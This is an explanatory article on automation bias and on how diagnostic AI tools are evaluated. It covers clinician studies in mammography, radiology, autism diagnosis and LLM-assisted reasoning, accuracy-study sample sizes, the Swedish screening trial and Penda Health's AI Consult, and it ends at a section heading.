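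Reported rates of automation bias are hard to compare without their denominators. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, reports a 7% rate of correct assessments being overturned by wrong AI advice. In the Swedish study, the 174 harmful switches were 54% of the correct first answers that the AI contradicted, but only 3% of all 5,439 readings.

### Does experience or training protect clinicians?

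The best-known experiment on this question is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct grade 79.7% of the time after a correct suggestion and 19.8% of the time after a wrong one. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

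The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. People often describe the result as a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20%, but right suggestions probably raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have achieved alone. If the inexperienced radiologists would have been right half the time without help, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points, not 60. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did include a baseline, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below it.

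Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a much sharper difference between junior and senior doctors. They gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 fictional breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. The researchers randomly assigned residents to one of two sets of these cases, and any case with a sound estimate in one set had a misleading estimate in the other. Early-stage residents recommended the right management in 77.3% of cases with sound estimates and 45.3% with misleading ones. For advanced residents, who had finished a rotation in breast imaging, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

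When the AI's estimates were misleading, residents put the case in the right category 93 times but recommended the wrong management in 18 of those cases (19.4%). A test that recorded only the category would have counted all 18 as successes. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues do not report how often this happened with sound estimates, so it is unclear how many of the 18 errors the AI caused. They also write that residents chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations, but their own totals give 26 out of 150 (17%), because residents made 101 right recommendations and only 75 of those can have followed a right category.

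The residents had some sense that the misleading estimates were wrong. Early-stage residents gave them a median confidence rating of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the sound estimates, but often followed the misleading ones. Advanced residents gave the misleading estimates a median rating of 1 and the sound ones a 5.

Clinicians' confidence in their decisions may be a poor guide to whether those decisions are right. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, studied software that highlights possible signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians each reviewed four real cases, two with the software and two without. With the software, they made the right decision in 20 of 32 reviews (62.5%) when it was right and 4 of 10 (40.0%) when it was wrong. Their average confidence, on a scale where 1 meant "confident"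 and 2 "very confident", was 1.31 when the software was right and 1.40 when it was wrong.

Trainees made the wrong decision all four times the software gave them a wrong suggestion, and fully trained clinicians did so two out of six times. These numbers are far too small to give reliable rates, and the cases may have been difficult even without the wrong suggestions. For one child, known as River, four of the six clinicians who saw a wrong suggestion made the wrong decision, compared with three of the six who worked without the software.

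The study is unusual because the same clinicians also filled in a usability questionnaire, which used the ten SUS statements, lightly reworded. Scoring the published answers by the usual rule gives an average of about 70, just above the benchmark of 68. Nineteen of the 21 clinicians thought that most people would learn the software quickly. Yet the group's decisions were right 57.1% of the time with the software and 66.7% without it. That difference could be chance, but nobody could have seen it from the questionnaire alone.

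Teaching doctors about AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered suggestions. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

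This average includes the three cases without planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. It was probably larger among physicians who read the wrong advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% chose to consult ChatGPT. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial had no untrained group. Untrained physicians might have done even worse, so the trial does not show that the training was useless.

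### When the tool misses something

When a tool misses a cancer, the radiologist has no mark to check, as there would be with a false alarm. A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham compared the two kinds of error using mistakes that a commercial tool had made. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammography cases alone and, six weeks later, with the tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), the readers' median sensitivity on the 14 cancers that the tool missed fell from 71% alone to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also fixated on these images slightly less often.

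On the 14 healthy cases with false marks, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. This may be because the tool gave each mark a suspicion score, and low scores reassured the readers. For one healthy woman, six of the ten readers flagged something when they worked alone, but only two did when the tool showed three marks with scores of 35% or less. A seeded-error test that included only false alarms could therefore make a tool look much safer than it is.

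### When a persuasive interface is safer

The experiments give very different values for the two clinician terms in the error equation:

| Study and clinicians | Share of outputs that were wrong | Final answer wrong after wrong output | Final answer wrong after right output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 30% | 55% | 18% |
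| Hedman and colleagues, all | 14% | 75% | 22% |
| Yi and colleagues, all | 5% | 42–49% | 8% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, early-stage (management) | 50% | 55% | 23% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, advanced (management) | 50% | 11% | 9% |
| Leroy and colleagues, all | 24% | 60% | 38% |

Skeptical clinicians reject good advice as well as bad, and most of a decent tool's advice is good, so making clinicians more skeptical is not always an improvement.

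Suppose a hospital can choose between two interfaces for the same tool. The careful one makes doctors look at the evidence before they accept a diagnosis, and the persuasive one shows a confident recommendation in large type:

| | Careful interface | Persuasive interface |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis wrong when the tool is wrong | 70% | 90% |
| Final diagnosis wrong when the tool is right | 8% | 4% |
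| Overall, if the tool errs in 10% of cases | 14.2% | 12.6% |
| Overall, if the tool errs in 30% of cases | 26.6% | 29.8% |

By the error equation, the persuasive interface does better if the tool errs in 10% of cases, although doctors who use it catch only one in ten of the tool's errors. It adds 20 wrong diagnoses for every 100 wrong outputs and prevents 4 for every 100 right ones. If e is the tool's error rate, the careful interface is safer when:

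> 20 × e > 4 × (1 − e), or e > 1/6 (about 17%)

Neither a satisfaction survey nor a seeded-error test that reported only how doctors responded to wrong outputs would show which interface is safer. The test would favor the careful interface whatever the value of e, and the survey might well favor the persuasive one because it requires less effort from the doctor.

Errors also rise faster with the persuasive interface if the tool gets worse, for example because the hospital buys a new scanner. Each additional percentage point of tool error adds 0.86 points to the final error rate with the persuasive interface and 0.62 with the careful one. If doctors working alone would be wrong in 20% of cases, both interfaces cause more errors than they prevent once the tool errs in more than about 19%, so at 30% the hospital should switch the tool off. These totals count all errors equally, so a hospital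 might still choose the careful interface when the tool errs in 10% of cases if it helped doctors catch more of the dangerous errors.

The same arithmetic makes the Swedish results look better. By the paper's percentages, correct suggestions raised accuracy by 16 percentage points (from 67% to 83%) and wrong ones lowered it by 16 (from 41% to 25%). If participants kept responding to suggestions the same way, the AI would have to be wrong about half the time before it lowered their overall accuracy.

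### Do planted errors exaggerate the danger?

Researchers usually plant many more errors than a good tool would make. Sánchez argues that the mammography experiment, where 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, shows that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice but not how large the effect would be in routine screening.

This is a fair objection to the raw number of mistakes, but we can partly correct for it by keeping the error rates for right and wrong suggestions fixed and changing the share of suggestions that are wrong. For the very experienced radiologists, the overall error rate is 28.7% when 30% of suggestions are wrong, and would be 19.5% if 5% were wrong. The correction assumes that radiologists would follow a wrong suggestion equally often if such suggestions were rare. They might follow it more often, because they would have little reason to check a program that is nearly always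 right.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to catch than real ones. If a tool mostly errs on cases that doctors also find difficult, doctors will miss many of its errors, but they would have got many of those cases wrong without it. In the Swedish study, 75% of final answers were wrong after wrong suggestions, but 59% of first answers to the same photographs were already wrong. The AI could have caused only the 16-point increase in wrong answers. Researchers who use a tool's own past mistakes, as the Nottingham team did, don't have to guess what realistic errors look like.

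The lack of consequences is harder to correct for. Nobody gets hurt when a doctor misdiagnoses a written case, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability. Doctors may be more careful with real patients, whom they can also examine again or send for another test, but they also have less time and more interruptions. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make pathologists overturn correct assessments more often, but it appeared to worsen the consequences for their performance.

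There is little evidence from real consultations to decide between these possibilities. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies of LLM support have used written cases or structured tasks. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians with and without the chatbot's help. The paper interprets this as strong evidence that physicians were not simply copying the AI. But a physician who accepted mostly sound advice would write much the same notes as one who reached the same conclusions alone, so the result reveals little about what happens when the chatbot is wrong.

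Bad advice from a colleague can mislead doctors too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered doctors' accuracy under either label. So if a tool replaces a colleague's second opinion, a fair comparison looks at how often each is wrong and how often doctors follow each one's errors.

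Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often don't show when AI is useful to clinicians. A doctor might ignore a tool's diagnosis but find an important test result in its summary. That is a good reason to measure other things as well, but a hospital still needs to know what happens when the diagnosis is wrong.

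### Adding wrong outputs to a usability test

A developer already recruiting clinicians for a usability test can include some wrong outputs at little extra cost. The cases need known diagnoses, and the wrong outputs should include both missed diseases and false alarms, preferably errors the tool has actually made. Preparing both a correct and a wrong output for each case, as Dusunceli Atman and colleagues did, prevents differences between cases from distorting the comparison.

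Asking clinicians for a diagnosis before they see the tool's can change the behavior the test is meant to measure. In the food experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, people followed wrong advice less often when they had to decide, wait or click before seeing it. If the real product shows its diagnosis immediately, clinicians who answer first may look more careful in the test than they will be at work. The developer can instead have a separate group diagnose the same cases without the tool. This gives an unaided error rate, though it cannot show which clinicians changed their minds.

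Participants should know that the tool makes mistakes, as they would from reading its instructions, but not how many the test includes. They should fill in the System Usability Scale (SUS) before the researchers reveal the errors. The moderator can then go through each error that a clinician accepted and ask whether she noticed anything wrong. Her answer may show whether the screen design kept her from seeing the evidence or she saw it and trusted the tool anyway.

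Suppose 20 clinicians each see six wrong outputs and 14 right ones, and they give wrong answers for half of the 120 wrong outputs. If their answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. But answers from the same clinician will be correlated, because some clinicians trust the tool more than others. With a correlation of 0.2, the 120 answers are only as informative as 60 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 13 points.

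Adding a second group of the same size would probably be enough to distinguish an interface where clinicians end up wrong after 70% of wrong outputs from one where they end up wrong after 90%. It would not reliably distinguish 8% from 4% after right outputs. The developer would need about 550 independent answers per interface for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and 20 clinicians with 14 right outputs each supply only 280. Yet when the tool errs in 10% of cases, the 4-point difference matters more than the 20-point one because it applies to the other 90% of patients.

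A test like this can show how often a particular kind of clinician accepts particular errors, and whether a new design helps them catch more. To work out how many patients will get a wrong diagnosis, the developer also needs to know how often the tool errs on ordinary patients. The test cannot measure this because the researchers chose how many errors to include.

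## How diagnostic accuracy is measured and how many cases it takes

Researchers run a diagnostic accuracy study to find out how often a tool errs on ordinary patients. They apply the tool to the kind of patients it will be used on, determine by other means (the reference standard) who has the disease, and count the errors. Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, judged diagnostic studies with QUADAS-2, a standard checklist for bias. It covers the selection of patients, the test, the reference standard, and "flow and timing", which includes whether every patient received both the test and the reference standard.

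### From choosing patients to counting errors

For a program that looks for cancer on mammograms, the intended patients are women who attend routine screening. Researchers include every woman who attends between two dates, or a random sample of them. If they leave out women whose images are blurred or who have breast implants, the results do not cover those women, though the hospital still has to screen them.

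The researchers then run the program with its settings fixed in advance. Most such programs give each image a score and flag the images that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. Researchers who choose the threshold after seeing the diagnoses can make the program look more accurate than it will be on new patients.

Data from test patients can also influence a program's design by accident. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, discuss a program that predicts a gene mutation from ultrasound images of thyroid cancers. Its sensitivity was 95% and its specificity 90%, but it was tested on only 42 patients. The developers may also have used those patients' data when choosing which image features to include.

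Next, the researchers determine which patients have the disease, without relying on the program. A woman with a suspicious mammogram gets a biopsy, but nobody biopsies thousands of women who seem healthy, so the researchers follow them for a year or more to see whether cancer appears. Li and Wang describe two studies with weaknesses at this step. One tested a protein-based classifier on 294 thyroid nodules, all of which surgeons later removed, so it left out patients whose nodules looked harmless. The other tested a program that combined ultrasound images with a molecular test result. For some patients who had no operation, the "benign" label depended partly on that same test, so the program was scored partly on whether it agreed with its own input.

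Finally, the researchers report missed cancers and false alarms separately. If 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, a program that clears everyone is 99% accurate and misses all 10. They also report errors for subgroups, such as women with dense breasts, because a good average can hide a group in which the program misses many cancers.

### How many patients an accuracy study needs

The number of patients depends on how precise the answer has to be. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives:

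> patients with the disease = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

To estimate sensitivity, researchers need 3.84 × p × (1 − p) / d² patients with the disease, where p is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points therefore takes 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 139 patients. People without the disease do not count toward this total. If 1% of the people tested have the disease, researchers must test about 13,900 to find 139 who do.

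Prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, also determines how much a positive result means:

> P(disease, given a positive result) = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease, it flags 90 of those 100 but also 990 of the 9,900 healthy people. Only 90 of its 1,080 positive results are correct.

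| Prevalence | Unselected patients needed to find 139 with the disease | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 278 | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 1,390 | 50% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 13,900 | 8% | 99.9% |

A tool whose positive results are right 8% of the time can still be useful if a positive result only leads to a second look. But a doctor who learned to rely on the tool in a specialist clinic, where half the patients had the disease, would trust its positive results far too much in general screening.

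Researchers can save work by taking 139 patients with the disease and a similar number without it from hospital records. This gives sound estimates of sensitivity and specificity if both groups are random samples of the patients who would normally take the test. Researchers then have to use the formula, with the real prevalence, to calculate the share of positive results that are correct. An unselected study at 1% prevalence would need about 139,000 people to get the same precision for a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the patients.

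A usability study uses far fewer cases. If ten clinicians each try a tool on the same five cases, they produce 50 readings of only five patients. Even if the tool is right about all five, its true error rate on similar cases could be as high as 45%, by the same calculation used for error-free usability tests. The results would be even less informative if the developer picked the cases to show what the tool can do.

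### Why a tool scores differently elsewhere

Sensitivity depends on which patients are in the study. Suppose a program catches 98% of obvious cancers and 60% of subtle ones. Its sensitivity is 94% if nine out of ten cancers in the study are obvious, but 79% if half are subtle.

Case selection can also distort comparisons with clinicians. The European Society of Breast Imaging's *ESR Essentials* summarizes a review of 16 studies. It reports results as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a program or reader scores a randomly chosen patient with cancer higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. In experiments with selected mammograms, the AI's AUC was 0.87 and the radiologists' was 0.81. When researchers instead compared the AI with the original readings of mammograms from consecutive women in screening programs, it did about as well as the radiologists. Experiments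 may put radiologists at a disadvantage, for example by withholding a woman's earlier images.

A program's results can also change when it moves to another hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography program on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The program's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first radiologist to read the images, but its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The data at these sites differed enough from the earlier data that the program's threshold needed resetting. A hospital using the old threshold would not have got the published balance of missed cancers and false alarms.

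The British sensitivities are low partly because the reference standard was strict. Follow-up lasted 39 months, so a cancer that was diagnosed three years after a normal mammogram could count as a miss. A study that stopped after one year would have reported a higher sensitivity for the same program and images.

Accuracy also depends on the equipment used to capture the images. Li and Wang cite an experiment in which a program assessed the same 100 slides of thyroid cells twice. Its AUC was 0.978 with images from a slide scanner and 0.895 with images from a smartphone. Training it on images with varied colors raised the smartphone figure to 0.960.

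With ultrasound, the operator chooses the images the AI analyses. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025) had 20 medical students and doctors scan the same five patients, each on the same machine throughout. The operators froze the image they thought was best, and a program called S-Detect classified the nodule as possibly benign or possibly malignant. Its accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator and averaged 71.3%, lower than the 80% it would have achieved by calling every nodule benign. It flagged the only cancer in just 15% of the scans.

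Each operator scanned only five patients, so a single mistake lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, and the range from 40% to 100% is less dramatic than it sounds. Given how often S-Detect was right about each patient, chance alone would leave about one operator in 20 with two right answers and one or two in 20 with all five. The experiment shows that the output can change with the image someone freezes, but not that some operators are consistently better. The experienced doctors got slightly less accurate output than the students (72.2% against 74.4%). Because it included only one cancer, the experiment also cannot show how often S-Detect would miss cancers in general.

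S-Detect also did not help the operators decide whom to biopsy. They changed their recommendation in 11 cases after seeing its output, four times for the better and seven for the worse.

### When agreement passes for accuracy

Establishing the true diagnosis is expensive, so some researchers use the treating clinician's diagnosis instead. Ba Srada and colleagues discuss a study of 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which an AI listed possible diagnoses. The clinician's final diagnosis was on the list in 84.2% of visits and at the top of it in 60.9%. But the clinicians could see the list before they chose, so Ba Srada and colleagues treat these figures as measures of agreement rather than accuracy.

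High agreement does not show that the AI was right, and neither did the 98% adoption rate for the traditional Chinese medicine tool. Agreement would still have been 84% if the list had contained the right diagnosis for only 70 of every 100 patients and clinicians had picked a wrong diagnosis from it for 14 of the other 30. Agreement can also understate the AI's accuracy if clinicians wrongly reject correct lists. The huge number of visits makes the estimate of agreement more precise but does not show who was right.

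Independent reviewers can settle some of these cases. In a study of 461 virtual urgent care visits, reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' in 67.1%. These ratings are more informative than an agreement rate, but the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI. The researchers also excluded visits in which the AI was not confident, and a clinic that used the tool for everyone would have to handle those visits too.

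### What happens when clinicians use the tool

A tool's accuracy on its own can differ from the accuracy of a clinician who uses it, so researchers measure the clinician and tool together in a reader study. Typically, the same clinicians diagnose the same cases with and without the tool, several weeks apart so that they forget the cases. Other researchers randomly assign clinicians or cases to one of the two conditions.

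*ESR Essentials* gives an example from mammography. With an AI's help, radiologists' sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%, without taking them longer. The useful result is the difference between reading with and without AI. The specificity itself is a poor guide to screening, where recalling more than 20 of every 100 healthy women would overwhelm the clinics. Reader studies usually include many more cancers than a screening clinic sees, and readers who expect cancer flag more images.

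A model can score much higher alone than physicians do when they use it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a late-2023 trial in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could consult their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference was 2 points (interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. However, the researchers had refined their own instructions to the model, while the physicians had to work out for themselves how to use it. The model's score also came from three runs on the same six cases, so its 16-point lead over the physicians without GPT-4 is uncertain (interval 2 to 30).

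With a newer model and a fixed format, the benefit of AI was clearer, but clinicians using it still did worse than the AI alone. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 clinicians, mostly kidney specialists, up to ten difficult written cases. One group answered alone. The other answered, saw GPT-5's suggestions and could then revise. The right diagnosis was among the clinician's top three in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it, compared with 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. In 178 cases the clinician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but clinicians corrected only 85 of these.

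Bentegeac and colleagues report that only 1 of 69 right answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. But the 69 appears to include every right first answer in the AI group, since 25.4% of that group's first answers, or about 69, were right. Some of the clinicians who gave these answers saw a correct suggestion, so the rate among those who saw an incorrect one must be higher than 1 in 69.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) comes closer to an ordinary appointment. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by an LLM. In about half of them, a separate AI listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the rest, the AI ran but its output was hidden, so the researchers could measure how often physicians made the same mistakes as the AI without seeing its suggestions.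 After adjustment, the right diagnosis was among the physician's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI's output displayed and 62.3% of those with it hidden. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians made a matching error 57% of the time if they saw it and 40% of the time if they did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers had chosen hard cases. Physicians did 44 points better with the AI on the hardest quarter of the cases and 8 points worse with it on the easiest quarter. If that pattern held in a real clinic, where most cases are easier, the tool could lower accuracy on average. But the researchers defined a case as hard if physicians without the AI had done badly on it, and each case had only about three unaided attempts. Some "hard" cases were therefore ones where those physicians were unlucky, and the AI group would look better on them even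 if the AI had no effect. The physicians rated their satisfaction with the tool at 4.46 out of 5, but that rating doesn't show whether the tool would lower accuracy in a clinic.

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions and orders tests one step at a time. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians without references scored 22% on the hard cases.

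The lead over physicians is far too large to be due to chance. With 304 hard cases, the margin of error on the 83% is only about 4 points. But no physician used MAI-DxO, so the study does not show how accurate the two would be together. The physicians also worked alone, without specialist colleagues. Published hard cases also cannot show how often the system would suspect a serious disease in someone with a trivial complaint. Microsoft plans a hospital study in which physicians will assess the same patients independently of the system, which avoids the problem with the 102,059 virtual visits.

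| Study | Could physicians without AI look things up? | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Yes | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Yes | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | No | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Simulated primary care | No | 62% | 75% | No clear difference from physicians |
| MAI-DxO, hard cases | Yes | 36% | Not tested | 83% |

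The first two rows show the share of available points scored, and the others show the share of cases diagnosed correctly. The two biggest gains from AI came in trials where the comparison group had no reference sources. In Microsoft's study, reference sources accounted for a 14-point gap between physicians, so a textbook might have produced part of the gain attributed to AI in the nephrology and primary care trials. A hospital whose doctors already use reference sources should expect a smaller benefit.

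### The Swedish mammography trial

Researchers know the correct diagnosis in written and simulated cases, but with real patients they often have to wait for it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, randomly assigned to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read each one. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at the screening, and others grew later.

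| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The higher sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), and AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. This is much stronger evidence than a reader study, because the radiologists were making real decisions about unselected women. But the evidence applies to the whole procedure, so a hospital that let the same AI replace both radiologists could not rely on it.

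Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, which matches the 29% increase in detection that Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, not from having fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers may have become dangerous later, but some might never have harmed the woman, and a two-year follow-up cannot distinguish between the two.

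Even in this trial, most recalls were false alarms. Sánchez reports that, among the first 80,033 women, radiologists recalled 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it, and found 6.1 and 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women respectively. Roughly a quarter of the recalled women in each group therefore had cancer, despite a specificity of 98.5%.

Gommers and colleagues found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41; 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). Lund University announced these final results under the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases". The researchers had set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly succeeded. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real reduction of 12%, they would have needed about 590,000 women in each group.

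## Evaluation in working clinics: opinions, errors and patient outcomes

The Swedish mammography trial tested one narrow task, and follow-up eventually revealed many of the missed cancers. In a general clinic, patients arrive with anything from a cold to chest pain, and most never return to say whether the diagnosis was right. AI Consult, the LLM tool that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health in Kenya, is a useful case because researchers have measured its users' opinions, how many errors they make with it and their patients' outcomes.

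### How AI Consult checks a visit

Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and an internship, and often no senior colleague to consult. She types the patient's complaint, history, tests, diagnosis and medicines into separate fields. Each time she leaves a field, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The model's instructions include Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of mistakes of different severity. The model returns a color, a reason for it and a suggested action.

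A green check mark means the model has no concerns. The clinician can click or ignore a yellow bell. Red alerts are for safety-critical problems, such as missing vital signs. After acknowledging a red alert, she can change her decision or keep it.

She therefore commits to a decision before she sees the model's feedback on it, which may reduce overreliance, as it did in the food experiments. The tool can also run without showing clinicians its output. In the 2025 study, it checked the comparison group's notes this way, so researchers know which alerts those clinicians would have received.

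### What users, reviewers and patients reported in 2025

After engineers fixed the alert loop that testers found, Penda gave the tool to 57 clinicians and withheld it from 49 others. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

In an anonymous survey, every respondent who had the tool said it improved the care they gave, and 75% said the improvement was substantial. But only 36 of the 57 clinicians responded, and those who disliked the tool may have been less likely to do so. The written comments were more mixed than the ratings. One user wrote that the tool "improves quality but also can mislead", and others complained of too many alerts and of advice that kept changing.

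To count errors, 108 physicians read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. For visits after the first month, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits, which implies a diagnostic error rate of about 35% without the tool and 29% with it.

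The reviewers often disagreed about what counted as a diagnostic error. Researchers measure such agreement with kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each find an error in 32% of records, they will agree on 56% of records by chance. The kappa for diagnosis was 0.23, so the reviewers agreed on about two-thirds. Such random disagreement affects both groups alike and would tend to hide a difference between them rather than create one.

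The length of the notes is a more serious problem. Reviewers saw only the record, and by the end of the study clinicians with the tool were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. The same diagnosis may look sounder when the clinician has written down more of the reasons for it. History-taking errors fell the most, by 32%, and these are the errors that fuller notes would reduce most. However, reviewers also found fewer wrong main diagnoses and fewer inappropriate medicines, which longer notes alone are less likely to explain.

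The 16% also reflects a campaign that Penda began in March. Penda coached the clinicians who had the tool, told them how often they left red alerts unresolved and recognized those who did well. In the first month, before the campaign, visits with the tool had only 6% fewer diagnostic errors, a difference that could be due to chance. A clinic that installed the software without the coaching might see little change.

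Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits, and about 39% answered. Among patients whose clinician had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (p = 0.23). Reviewers found diagnostic errors in roughly a third of visits, yet about 96% of the patients who answered felt better. Many probably had infections that would have cleared up regardless of the diagnosis.

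Patients' reports can even make worse care look better. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to go elsewhere for further care (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven about patients whose clinicians had the tool and five about other patients. One patient in each group died. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have the tool. It was running in the background and raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see. The other was an infant with a fever and low oxygen whose clinician had the tool. It recommended oxygen, but red alerts were not yet reliably visible, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. A study of the model's accuracy would have counted its advice about the infant as a success.

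The review of these reports found no case where the tool's advice created a new danger. In three cases, though, the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative. In one of these, a woman in early pregnancy received a drug she should not have had.

### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports a larger test of patient outcomes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They randomized clinicians instead of patients because what a clinician learned from an alert could affect how they treated later patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis, though it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice.

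The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as having failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two family physicians judged each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool.

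Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After statistical adjustment, however, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which for an outcome this rare means about 23% fewer failures with the tool. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

### Why the raw and adjusted figures point different ways

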